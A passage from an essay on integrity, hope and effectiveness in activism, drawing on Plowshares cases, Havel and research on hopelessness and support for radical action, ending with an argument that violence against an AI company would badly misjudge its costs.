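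Nepstad (2004), in *Disciples and Dissenters*, concluded that religious and expressive movements may choose their methods partly for reasons other than whether they work. The orthodox Plowshares group in Britain treated prison as part of its witness and refused bail. One member, the priest Martin Newell, thought that accepting bail would have limited their influence to people who already agreed. He may have been right, but a group that values going to prison for its own sake has less reason to check whether refusing bail helps it reach anyone else.

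The best reply is that caring whether one's work is effective can be part of integrity. A doctor who says she cares about her patients but never checks whether her treatment helps them is failing by her own standards. Havel also leaves room for concern about results. He speaks of working for something because it is good and "not just because it stands a chance to succeed", which allows the chance of success to be one reason among others. In another version of the passage, *Never Hope Against Hope*, he calls hope "an ability to work for something to succeed".

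Some Plowshares activists acted from conscience and also planned their defence carefully. In 1996 three women broke into a British Aerospace site and hammered on an attack aircraft bound for Indonesia, whose army had killed about 200,000 people in East Timor. They left a video at the scene showing that they had already tried lawful ways to stop the sale. The police seized it, so it became evidence and the jury saw it. The women hired a lawyer with a strong record in political cases. The jury acquitted them and a supporter, Angie Zelter, in the movement's first full acquittal. Zelter then designed Trident Plowshares.

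Even if integrity requires being effective, someone who will probably fail can still have it, because she can judge her decisions without waiting for the outcome. She can ask whether her project would matter if it succeeded, compare it with other things she could do, show it to people who will criticise it, and drop it when the evidence turns against it. Meeting this standard doesn't depend on her odds, so a researcher with a 2% chance of success can do it. The standard is still demanding, because she may have to abandon work that she loves and that her friends are doing.

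### When nothing seems to be off limits

Hopelessness can also make people more willing to consider extreme action. *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 332 German students about tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims about foreign policy. People who thought their group could bring about change were more likely to support ordinary protest and less likely to support extreme methods such as violence. Anger was linked mainly to support for ordinary protest, and contempt to support for extreme methods.

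Becker and Tausch argue in a later review that people are most likely to support radical action when they think their group has little power and feel contempt for the authorities. An angry person usually still wants the other side to behave differently, but someone who feels contempt has given up on them. If she has also given up on persuasion, she may see no reason to hold back.

These were surveys of attitudes, and hardly anyone who feels hopeless goes on to hurt people. The protesters Ayanian and colleagues studied had little faith in their political chances and intended to protest peacefully. But a sense of duty does not reliably prevent violence, because a person can sincerely believe that violence is her duty. Ayanian and colleagues cite research on people in intractable conflicts who fight because they feel obliged to defend sacred values.

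Caring about effectiveness helps here too, because it means counting the harm an action might do. Someone convinced that nearly everyone will die soon may think she has nothing left to damage. Suppose an attack on an AI company would halve humanity's chance of survival by discrediting everyone else who is trying to slow development. If she puts that chance at 1%, the attack seems to lower it by only half a percentage point. But if the chance is really 50%, the attack lowers it by 25 points, fifty times as much as she thought.
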